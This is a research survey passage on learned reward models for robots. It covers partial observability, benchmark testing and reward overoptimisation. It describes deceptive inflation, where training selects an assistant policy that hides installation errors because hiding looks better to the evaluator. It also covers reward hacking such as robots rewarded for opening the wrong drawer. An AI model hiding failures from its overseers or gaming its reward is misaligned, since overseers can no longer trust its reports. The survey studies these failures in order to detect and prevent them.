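When CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try to install it and show any errors, but hiding errors looks better to the person, so training selects the policy that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy and a larger average overestimation error, here 1.5 against 0. The person would have to be quite suspicious to prevent this, since with these values hiding errors looks better unless q is above 5/6.

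When CUDA rarely succeeds and the person is very suspicious, the best policy is to stop after the driver. But stopping looks like a hidden failure, so training selects a policy that tries to install CUDA, which will probably fail visibly. This is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true return (3.5 here) to keep the person from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that appears best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to one that is best but doesn't appear so. More suspicion therefore doesn't reliably help, and in this example it replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification.

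A training system that knew exactly what the person believes on seeing each log could try to work backwards to the true returns. Whether it can succeed depends on which outcomes share a log. The person's choices depend only on the average return they expect behind each observation o,

Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where s is a sequence of states, B(s | o) is the probability the person gives it and G(s) is its return. Now change G by some amount G′ whose average is zero behind every observation. All the averages stay the same, and so does every choice the person would make. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine G, up to a constant, only if no such G′ exists apart from zero. They count only changes that could come from assigning rewards to individual states. In their notation, the condition is ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}, where B takes the averages and Γ adds up the rewards of states into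 returns.

The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation has a return of 11 and leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, returns of 31 with suppression and −9 without it also average 11. No comparison can rule out these alternative returns, and a policy trained on them would always suppress errors. In another example, which involves a different package, the condition holds and the comparisons determine the returns. Noisy observations can also meet the condition if they carry enough information to distinguish every sequence of states and the person reasons correctly from them.

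Lang and colleagues then simulated four cases. Ordinary training never found the best policy, but training that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The simulations used the person's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for a real person evaluating a complicated task.

### More cameras, force and touch

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing information. A second camera often helps when the gripper or another object blocks the first. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a reward model judged task completion correctly in 92.8% of real attempts with several views and 83.9% with one. Another approach is to give the robot a movable camera. *Recovering the View* (2026) is a benchmark in which one arm must move a camera after something blocks the view of the other arms' work.

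The reward also depends on how the views are combined. *RMTL* (2026) scores each moment separately from six fixed cameras, finds that the scores differ substantially, and uses their mean as the reward. Averaging smooths out random disagreement, but it also dilutes the score from a camera that is right when the others are wrong. If five cameras that can't see a gap under the object each give 0.9 and the one that can see it gives 0.1, the mean is still 0.77.

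Some outcomes aren't visible from any angle, but force and touch sensors can supply the missing information. A bottle with a slightly loose cap, for example, looks the same as one with a tight cap. *TaRL* (2026) compares a visual and a tactile reward over a successful gear assembly. The visual reward rose quickly, then levelled off once the gripper reached the right position, while the tactile reward kept rising until the assembly was complete. Robots' success rates also suggest that contact readings carry information that images lack. The connector-insertion policy in *ContactDP* (2026) succeeded in 40.0% to 70.4% of attempts with vision alone, depending on the connector, 87.4% to 93.2% with force readings added, and 95.8% to 100% with touch as well.

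A reward based on touch can also miss failures, because a peg probably feels much the same in the wrong hole as in the right one. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) therefore uses one model to check from images whether the robot is heading for the requested hole and another to check from touch whether the peg is going in. An attempt counts as a success only if it meets both conditions. Touch sensors can also reintroduce systematic error. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) notes that the baseline reading of cheap tactile pads varies after replacement, so a reward with a fixed threshold would need recalibrating each time the pads are changed.

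A sensor used only for the reward doesn't have to be on the finished robot. In a pouring task, for example, a thermal camera can measure the liquid level during training while the policy learns to work from ordinary images. But someone has to choose and install the sensor for each task, and even then researchers may not trust it to decide the outcome. In *ARS* (2026), a robot fastens three screws on the back of a washing machine while the system monitors torque and rotation time. The system automatically fails any attempt that runs out of time, but a person has to confirm that all three screws are tight before an attempt counts as a success.

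### Testing the result by acting on it

A tight bottle cap and a loose one can look the same, so a person checks by turning the bottle upside down or trying to unscrew the cap. Either action makes the two states produce different observations. Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022), in *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, taught robots to find such actions for themselves and used the results as rewards.

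The experiments use three tasks in which success is hard to see. A simulated hand has to lock a door whose latch is out of sight, using a knob with four identical handles, so each visible knob position could correspond to any of four latch positions. A simulated arm has to stack three identical-looking blocks with the heaviest at the bottom. A real three-fingered robot hand has to tighten a four-pronged valve that stands in for a screw.

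Training starts with a classifier D, which looks at a single observation and estimates whether it shows a success. The robot learns a first policy from this classifier and usually fails, which provides examples of failure. The experimenters supply examples of success as physical objects that the robot can handle, such as a properly locked door. A second policy, the checking policy, then learns to act on both kinds of example so that D can tell them apart afterwards. It learned to pull on the door, poke the bottom block and try gently to unscrew the valve. Finally, the robot learns the task again, with a reward at the end of each attempt of

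D(o_T) + λ D(o\*),

where o_T is the observation when the attempt ends and o\* the observation after the check. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1,000, so the check dominates. They measured success from the true state, such as the angle of the latch, and not from the check.

| | Door | Blocks | Screw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, trained on the classifier alone | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Success, trained with the check | 64% | 85% | 82% |
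| Success, trained with the check and using it to retry | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| Success, trained on the true state | 71% | 96% | 87% |
| Accuracy of the check itself | 99% | 85% | 98% |

In the door task, limited sensing affected the policy as well as the reward. A reward computed from the true state was always correct about the latch, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 71% of the time because it still couldn't observe the latch while turning the knob. Letting the robot pull on the door after each attempt, and try again if the door opened, gave the policy the missing information too.

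A check can disturb what it measures. Even properly stacked towers topple easily, which helps explain why the block check was the least accurate and why it needed about 7,000 example towers, compared with 110 examples of locked doors and one of a tight screw. For the door, Huang and colleagues added a separate fixed handle so that pulling wouldn't turn the latch. A check can also give false positives. A door jammed into its frame stays shut when pulled, like a locked one, so a policy trained on the pull would earn reward for jamming it. Because the check is part of the internal reward, an experimenter still has to look at the latch to verify that the door is locked.

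Newer systems let a general-purpose model choose what to test. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the model has to sort blocks by hardness. In one trial with vision alone, it mistook a hard block for a soft one and put it on the wrong plate. With touch, it squeezed the same kind of block, detected the sharp edge of the indentation and chose correctly. *LEAF* (2026) gives robot agents a general rule to check the assumption behind any hard-to-undo action first, using a small reversible test such as lifting an object partway.

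When no test is possible, a judge can at least report uncertainty instead of guessing. The verifier in *ProactiveVLA* (2026) must answer "uncertain" when something blocks the view, or when the robot is visibly touching an object but the object shows no visible change. That rule would cover a robot slipping against a wall. *Know Your Body* (2026) likewise records an outcome that nobody could observe as "unknown", and withholds the planner's account of its success from the verifying model.

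An "uncertain" verdict must be converted to a number before it can serve as a reward. Using the average value of past uncertain cases brings back E[R | o], which changes with the policy. Using zero removes the incentive to fail out of sight, but it also penalises good work that the camera misses. This could lead to overjustification again, since a policy might take a slower or clumsier route just to stay in view.

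## How reward models are tested before use

Before a reward model trains a robot, its developers usually run it on recordings of attempts whose outcomes they already know. This static test doesn't require anyone to operate a robot, and it lets developers compare models on the same recordings. But the recordings are fixed, while a robot in training keeps making new attempts, increasingly of the kind the reward model scores highly.

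Static tests check how far a reward model's scores are from human scores and whether the model ranks better attempts above worse ones, tells success from failure, and responds sensibly to changes in the instruction. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Error against human scores

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built a benchmark called RoboRewardBench from 2,831 recorded attempts by 14 types of robot. Each model watches an attempt, reads the instruction and gives a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). A 4 means that the robot missed a single minor requirement. The benchmark's measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score r̂ and the correct score r over N attempts:

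MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|.

Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failures from them. One method changes the instruction but keeps the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a complete failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot, and a partial success if it is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. The other method cuts a successful video short. A person then checked every test example and discarded those whose score the video didn't justify. Their benchmark also includes 1,000 attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on tasks they choose themselves, so those failures occurred naturally.

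| Model | MAE, whole benchmark | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B trained further on about 45,000 scored examples from much the same sources, though with different task descriptions. A model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common, and four of the 22 models tested had larger errors.

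The benchmark probably overstates how well GPT-5 mini performs. Lee and colleagues used the model to plan the altered instructions and check the manufactured failures, and they dropped examples that it rejected. GPT-5 mini easily beats the untrained Qwen model on the whole benchmark, but does slightly worse than it on RoboArena, where people assigned the scores.

The averages also don't show how widely error varies between sources. RoboReward 8B's error is 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

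Mean absolute error doesn't show which mistakes a reward model makes. Suppose five attempts deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One model gives 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives 5, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.8. The first scores four attempts one point too low, while the second gives full marks to the worst attempt, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to repeat that attempt's failure.

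Lee and colleagues show scoring mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics. In one video, the robot misses a drawer's handle and the drawer stays closed, yet the model gives 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opens the drawer and the model gives 2. In a third, the robot is supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but only holds it above the towel, and the model gives 5. In the model's description of the first video, the gripper closes around the handle and drags the box. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in how such an action usually goes instead of tracking what happened.

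A reward model with a low mean error should therefore usually give close scores on recordings similar to those in the test. An experiment with a smaller version, RoboReward 4B, shows how similar they need to be. When trained without the manufactured failures, it did as well on RoboArena as the full version (0.797 against 0.806), but its error on the whole benchmark was 1.450 instead of 0.845. A developer who had tested only on RoboArena would have considered the two versions equally good.

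### Ranking better attempts above worse ones

It's hard to put a number on many failed attempts. A robot that carries a cup most of the way and then drops it has arguably made a lot of progress, or none. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, get around this by training a reward model partly on comparisons. Their model, Robometer, sees two videos and one instruction, and learns to predict which video fulfils the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

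- a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores
- attempts at two different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction should win
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot had undone its work

Robometer also learns from successful videos to estimate progress at each moment and the probability that the task is complete. Its training set contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures that nobody had scored.

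Researchers often test reward models by checking whether predicted progress rises with time during a successful attempt. Robometer's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with time on recordings from laboratories whose data it had not trained on. But a model could score a perfect 1 on this test by outputting only the elapsed time, regardless of what the robot did.

Comparing different attempts at the same task is more informative. Kendall's τ takes every pair of attempts of different quality and computes

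τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Robometer scored 0.64, which means it ordered 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. RoboReward 4B and 8B scored 0.50 and 0.47. Part of this gap may come from RoboReward's five-point scale, because coarse scores tie more often and a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator.

Liang and colleagues also trained a version of Robometer on progress alone, without comparisons or failed attempts. Its correlation with time was 0.93, almost the same as the full model's, but its τ was only 0.31. The time-based test barely distinguished a model that ranks attempts well from one that ranks them poorly.

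A good ranking is enough to pick the better of two attempts or the best hundred recordings from a large collection, but not to determine which attempts a training system should count as successes.

### Telling success from failure

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, obtain a success detector without training one. They show a general vision-language model the video, state that the robot completes the task, and ask whether this is true. Instead of reading the model's written answer, they use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the next word:

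r = log P("True" | video, instruction).

One method for detecting success combines how much the model's score for "True" rises relative to "False" during the attempt with the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video. On 279 attempts, 129 of them failures, the method reached an AUROC of 0.965 with the larger of two Qwen models and 0.939 with the smaller, compared with 0.930 for Robometer.

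A more recent test includes models from autumn 2026. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026; a different Chen, working alone) trained a judge on 52,598 attempts and compared it with general-purpose models on two sets of attempts. The first set contains 268 new attempts by the SO-101, a type of robot included in the judge's training. The second contains 459 attempts from laboratories and robot set-ups absent from its robot training.

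| Model | AUROC, familiar robot | AUROC, unseen set-ups | Balanced accuracy, unseen set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 0.993 | 0.890 | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, from which Chen trained it | 0.979 | 0.900 | 79.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.989 | 0.865 | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.987 | 0.862 | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.978 | 0.861 | 73.9% |
| Robometer | 0.777 | 0.818 | 59.8% |

RoboJev's extra training helped on the familiar robot, but elsewhere the original model did at least as well. The comparison with the GPT and Claude models is less fair because RoboJev saw ten frames of each attempt, plus final views from other cameras where available, while they saw four frames. Chen had also looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, so its scores may be slightly too high.

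Robometer's AUROC falls from 0.930 in the TOPReward test to 0.818 on the unseen set-ups, even though those recordings come from Robometer's own developers. TOPReward's results vary even more, with its progress estimates correlating with time at about 0.94 in its developers' tests and 0.40 in Liang and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different recordings and slightly different formulas, and TOPReward is sensitive to how the prompt is formatted. An AUROC of 0.965 applies to a particular model, prompt and set of recordings, so a developer with a new robot needs to measure AUROC again.

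A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good threshold. When any output above 0.5 counts as a success, Robometer's balanced accuracy on the unseen set-ups is only 59.8%. RoboJev's predicted probabilities of success are also less reliable on these set-ups, where they differ from the actual frequency by about 15 percentage points on average and are often too low. On the familiar robot, the average difference is about 3 points.

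Liang and colleagues tested failure detection more directly, on 100 attempts of which 70 had failed. Robometer caught 77% of the failures and passed 70% of the successes, averaged over seven tasks. RoboReward 4B caught 69% and passed 63%. GPT-5 mini, second on RoboRewardBench, passed every success but caught only 20% of the failures. Unlike RoboRewardBench, this test required it to estimate progress throughout the video, but its low mean error on that benchmark did not indicate that it would miss so many failures.

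### Choosing a threshold

A developer can make a lenient judge stricter by raising the threshold. In *VLAW*, a training method by Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), a robot policy practises inside a video model that predicts what each action would lead to. A reward model then decides which of these imagined attempts succeeded, by the rule

R = 1 if P("yes") > α, and 0 otherwise.

The policy trains only on real successes and attempts that pass. Raising α makes the reward model more conservative, which keeps more failures out of the training data but also discards more successes.

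The following numbers are invented. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and a threshold of 0.9 accepts 60% of successes and 3% of failures. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts by a fairly good policy and by a poor one.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy succeeds 40% of the time: accepted successes | 360 | 240 |
| Accepted failures | 120 | 18 |
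| Failures among accepted attempts | 25% | 7% |
| Policy succeeds 10% of the time: accepted successes | 90 | 60 |
| Accepted failures | 180 | 27 |
| Failures among accepted attempts | 67% | 31% |

The stricter threshold suits VLAW because the system can easily replace a discarded success by generating more imagined attempts. Successes on a real robot are harder to replace. The right threshold also depends on the policy. Even at 0.9, almost a third of the attempts the poor policy learns from would be failures, although the reward model's error rates are the same for both policies.

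VLAW raised the success rate on real tasks by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and training on the imagined attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points. But Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the reward model on success labels from their own robot, because it wasn't accurate enough without them.

### Changing the instruction

A reward model should change its score when the instruction changes in meaning, and keep it when only the wording changes.

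Chen and colleagues tested the first requirement for TOPReward by scoring 20 videos against each of their 20 instructions, then rescaling the grid of scores so that every row and column added up to 1. A model that ignored the instructions would average 0.05 on the correct pairs. TOPReward averaged 0.42 with the smaller Qwen model, and Robometer averaged 0.149. In a separate check on 150 successful attempts, TOPReward's average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The model clearly responds to the instruction, but reading its raw output as the chance of success would be badly misleading.

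Most of the wrong instructions in the 20-instruction test describe a very different task from the one the robot performed. It is harder to catch a robot that follows the instruction correctly except for using the wrong object. A reward model can pass the test and still reward the robot for choosing the wrong bowl, unless the test includes instructions that differ from the correct one only in the object.

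The second requirement is that a reward model give the same video the same score when the instruction is paraphrased, for example from "put the cup on the plate" to "place the cup onto the plate". *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, a 2026 paper by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, introduces the RoboRMBench benchmark for this and reports that vision-language reward models are sensitive to paraphrasing. Chen cites the paper for this known failure but didn't test RoboJev for it.

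Such a test is easy to add because it needs only several wordings of each instruction, with no new recordings or labels. But it measures only consistency, so a model that gives every closed drawer 5 out of 5 under all wordings would do perfectly, whether or not those scores are accurate.

### Whether a good score leads to a good policy

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether a reward model's error predicts how good the policies trained with it will be. They took reward models from different stages of training, measured each one's error on held-out recordings, and used each to train robot policies on three tasks. More accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence that a developer training a reward model for a known task can use its error to tell whether the model is improving. It is weaker evidence that error can guide a choice between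 unrelated models, because most of the models in the experiment were versions of a single one.

They also trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward and measured success over 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
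| A person | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the benchmark, where RoboReward 8B had the lower error. But two reward models and two tasks are too few to show how closely policy performance follows the benchmark score.

Liang and colleagues found a case in which RoboReward did much worse. Their robot had to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. They used the smaller RoboReward 4B and counted an attempt as a success whenever the model scored it 5 out of 5. During training, it flagged 6 real successes and 45 false ones, often because the robot had handled something other than the bowl. Robometer flagged 18 real successes and no false ones. The policy trained with Robometer improved from 20% to 85%, and the one trained with RoboReward improved to 55%.

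This result is consistent with RoboRewardBench because RoboReward's developers designed it to score finished attempts, while Liang and colleagues used it during attempts and let a score of 5 at any point end the attempt. If a judge has a 2% chance of a false positive on each check, and its errors are independent, then 30 checks during a failed attempt have a 45% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.98³⁰). A test that scores each recording once measures only the 2% rate. Developers who plan to check for success throughout an attempt should test the model that way too.

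Static scores should be most informative when the reward model will only judge fixed recordings. TOPReward used its reward model to give more weight to the useful parts of 50 demonstrations per task, and the resulting policies beat ordinary imitation on all six tasks tested. All the demonstrations already existed, so the policy couldn't generate new attempts that exploited the reward model's mistakes.

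### Why low error can't guarantee a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove when a low error is enough. Let D(s, a) be how often action a in state s appears in the data, R the true reward and R̂ the reward model. The error is the average difference between them, as a share of the range of R:

ε = Σ D(s, a) |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range(R).

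Regret measures how much worse a policy π is than the best possible one:

Regret(π) = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min),

where J is the average true return. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

The first result is that if every combination of state and action appears in the data with positive probability, a small enough average error ε guarantees low regret. The error on a combination that makes up a share D(s, a) of the data is at most ε / D(s, a), so a tiny ε makes the reward model accurate everywhere. But how small ε must be depends on the rarest combination, which is extremely rare in any realistic task.

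The second result concerns a fixed error bound, ε. If a high-regret policy visits only state-action combinations that make up less than ε of the data, then some reward model with error below ε makes that policy optimal. One such model gives the highest possible reward to every combination the policy visits and matches the true reward everywhere else. It differs from the true reward on less than ε of the data, so its error stays below ε. Under this model, the bad policy receives the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can do better.

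Suppose the box-pushing robot drives against a wall in 0.5% of recorded steps, and a reward model scores those steps 1 instead of 0 but is right about all the others. The model's average error is 0.005, which looks excellent, but a policy that drives to the wall and stays there will earn nearly the maximum reward while moving no boxes. To rule out an error of even 0.1 on those steps, the average error would have to be below 0.0005. Adding more test recordings from the same source doesn't help, since steps against a wall would still make up 0.5% of them.

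Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point, as is common with language models. These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error can still be harmful, but not how often training produces such a model or how often a policy exploits its errors.

Error can also be too pessimistic. A reward model that scores every step exactly twice as high as it should has a large error, but the same policies are optimal under it. So are they after some kinds of reward shaping, such as adding a bonus for getting closer to the goal and deducting it for moving away. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes this kind of shaping, and then computes

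distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between them. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in harmless ways and 1 for exact opposites. EPIC still depends on which states and actions the experimenter compares, so a rarely sampled wall remains a problem. Skalse and colleagues later developed a family of distances, STARC (2023), for which they proved both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret. All of these distances require the true reward in a form that a computer can evaluate. This makes them useful in simulators but hard to apply to a task such as folding a towel, for which nobody has written that reward down.

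### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied the link between reward models' static test scores and the resulting policies more extensively for language models, which can be trained without a robot. The usual static test gives the reward model two answers to the same question and checks whether it gives a higher score to the one people preferred.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained policies on many reward models in a synthetic setting, where a known reward stood in for human judgement (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?*). The reward models' accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with how good the policies became, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on how the researchers measured it, including which answers they compared.

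In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for test designs that predict better. They recommend that the good and bad answers differ in correctness and as little else as possible, so that a reward model can't score well by preferring longer or better formatted answers. An equivalent test for robots would compare two videos that look the same except that in one the robot picks up the wrong bowl. They also recommend using many comparisons per question and answers from a variety of models.

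*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the best of four answers in most of its categories, so guessing is right only 25% of the time. Its scores correlate well with performance when the reward model is used to select the best of several finished answers. They are less reliable for predicting performance in reinforcement learning, which also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of base models.

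*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks those answers perfectly.

Under the simple learning rule from the background section, a policy can learn faster from a less accurate reward model if that model's scores are further apart. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose a good or a bad answer, and α = 0.1. A perfectly accurate reward model scores the answers 0.51 and 0.49, so the average is 0.50, and choosing the good answer raises its preference by 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Another reward model scores them 1 and 0 but swaps the scores 20% of the time. The good answer's preference then changes by +0.025 in 80% of cases and −0.025 in the rest, for an average of +0.015, which is 30 times the increase from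 the accurate model.

Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix this example. But the spread of scores also depends on the policy, which is a harder problem. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that clearly separates one language model's answers may give another's answers almost identical scores, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another.

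## How training enlarges a reward's errors

A reward model's mistake does little harm while the policy rarely produces the behaviour it affects. But training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even when the score is wrong. How quickly a wrongly rewarded behaviour spreads depends on how its score compares with those of the policy's other rollouts, and researchers can often work this out before training starts.

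### How training reweights rollouts

Many training methods maximise expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy. Let p₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces the rollout τ, p(τ) its probability after training, and r(τ) its reward. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(τ) log(p(τ) / p₀(τ)),

which is 0 if training has changed nothing and grows as the two policies move apart. Training then maximises

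Σ p(τ) r(τ) − β · KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

If p is the best choice, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another can't raise this total. Adding a small probability δ to the rollout τ changes the total by

δ · [r(τ) − β log(p(τ) / p₀(τ)) − β],

so the bracket must have the same value for every rollout. Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises. A large β means weak optimisation and a small β strong optimisation. Real algorithms only approximate this optimum, and they can also discover behaviour that the initial policy never produced, which reweighting can't do.

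Now group the rollouts by outcome. When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so training multiplies an outcome's share by roughly

1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all rollouts) / β.

An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall average. A failure can meet this condition even if the reward model scores it lower than a success.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot succeeds in 20% of its rollouts, handles the wrong object in 15% and fails in some other way in 65%. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.64, 0.61 and 0.20, so the average reward is 0.35. At 1/β = 2, the three multipliers are exp(1.28) = 3.60, exp(1.22) = 3.39 and exp(0.40) = 1.49. After renormalising, the shares are about 33%, 23% and 44%. Success has risen by 13 points and wrong-object handling by 8, while other failures have fallen by 21. An experimenter who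 tracked only success would see an improvement and miss the increase in wrong-object handling.

### When success rises and then falls

Stronger optimisation eventually makes the agent favour whichever scores higher, success or the wrong behaviour, even if the difference is small. The table continues the example and adds a version in which the reward model gives wrong-object failures a score of 0.70 instead of 0.61.

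| 1/β | Success, wrong object scores 0.61 | Wrong object | Success, wrong object scores 0.70 | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 31% | 26% |
| 10 | 63% | 35% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 86% | 14% | 6% | 94% |

The two versions are hard to tell apart at 1/β = 2, but by 1/β = 50 success dominates in one and has almost disappeared in the other. Even when the reward model ranks success first, the wrong behaviour more than doubles before it declines, because it keeps growing until the average reward reaches 0.61. Real scores also vary within each outcome, so the result of strong optimisation depends on which outcome has the highest individual scores.

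The classic sign of *overoptimisation* is a true score that rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and defined its score as the true score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preference labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and recorded the gold score.

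They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, while in reinforcement learning the policy itself changes. With d = √KL as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score followed

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a describes the early gain and b how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

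In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though the paper warns that this result may depend on its settings.

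Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true score by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This fraction is always positive, so selecting on a noisy proxy raises the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score indicates. Since the gold score fell instead, the proxies probably also made systematic errors that optimisation exploited.

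The same pattern appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences as the outside measure. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

More data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were proportional to this quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. In their main experiment, the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted almost equally well (R²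 of 0.990 against 0.992), while the square root of the number fitted much worse (0.803). The result held when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting derived above.

Watching for a fall in the true score would catch this kind of overoptimisation, but it would miss the weaker stage, at 1/β = 2 in the example, where success is still rising and a particular failure is rising too.

### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

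In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this combination in robots trained on current reward models. In their drawer task, a simulated arm has to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The outcome labels come from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which the reward model can't access.

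The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts, and another 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Each training run used 5,040 rollouts. The reward was the probability of success estimated from eight frames by Robometer, the reward model trained partly on comparisons. In the control, Luo and colleagues kept the policy, algorithm and number of rollouts the same but used the simulator to compute the reward as the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. They then tested each policy in the same 512 starting situations.

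| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in every run trained with Robometer's reward. Training with Robometer produced 9.2 points (±3.8) more wrong-object failures than training with true completion as the reward. Three more runs with each reward brought the difference to 8.3 points, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). RoboReward-8B, which had the lowest error on its developers' benchmark, did no better, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

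The developers' recipe rewards estimated progress and ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, this threshold ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. It would therefore have ended many attempts with the wrong drawer open and recorded them as finished.

In a second set of runs, Luo and colleagues started from a policy that had already trained on both reward models and compared the outcomes from each starting situation before and after training on Robometer. Of the rollouts that had failed in some other way, 189 became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The increase in wrong-object failures therefore came almost entirely from attempts that had achieved little, as the reweighting rule predicts.

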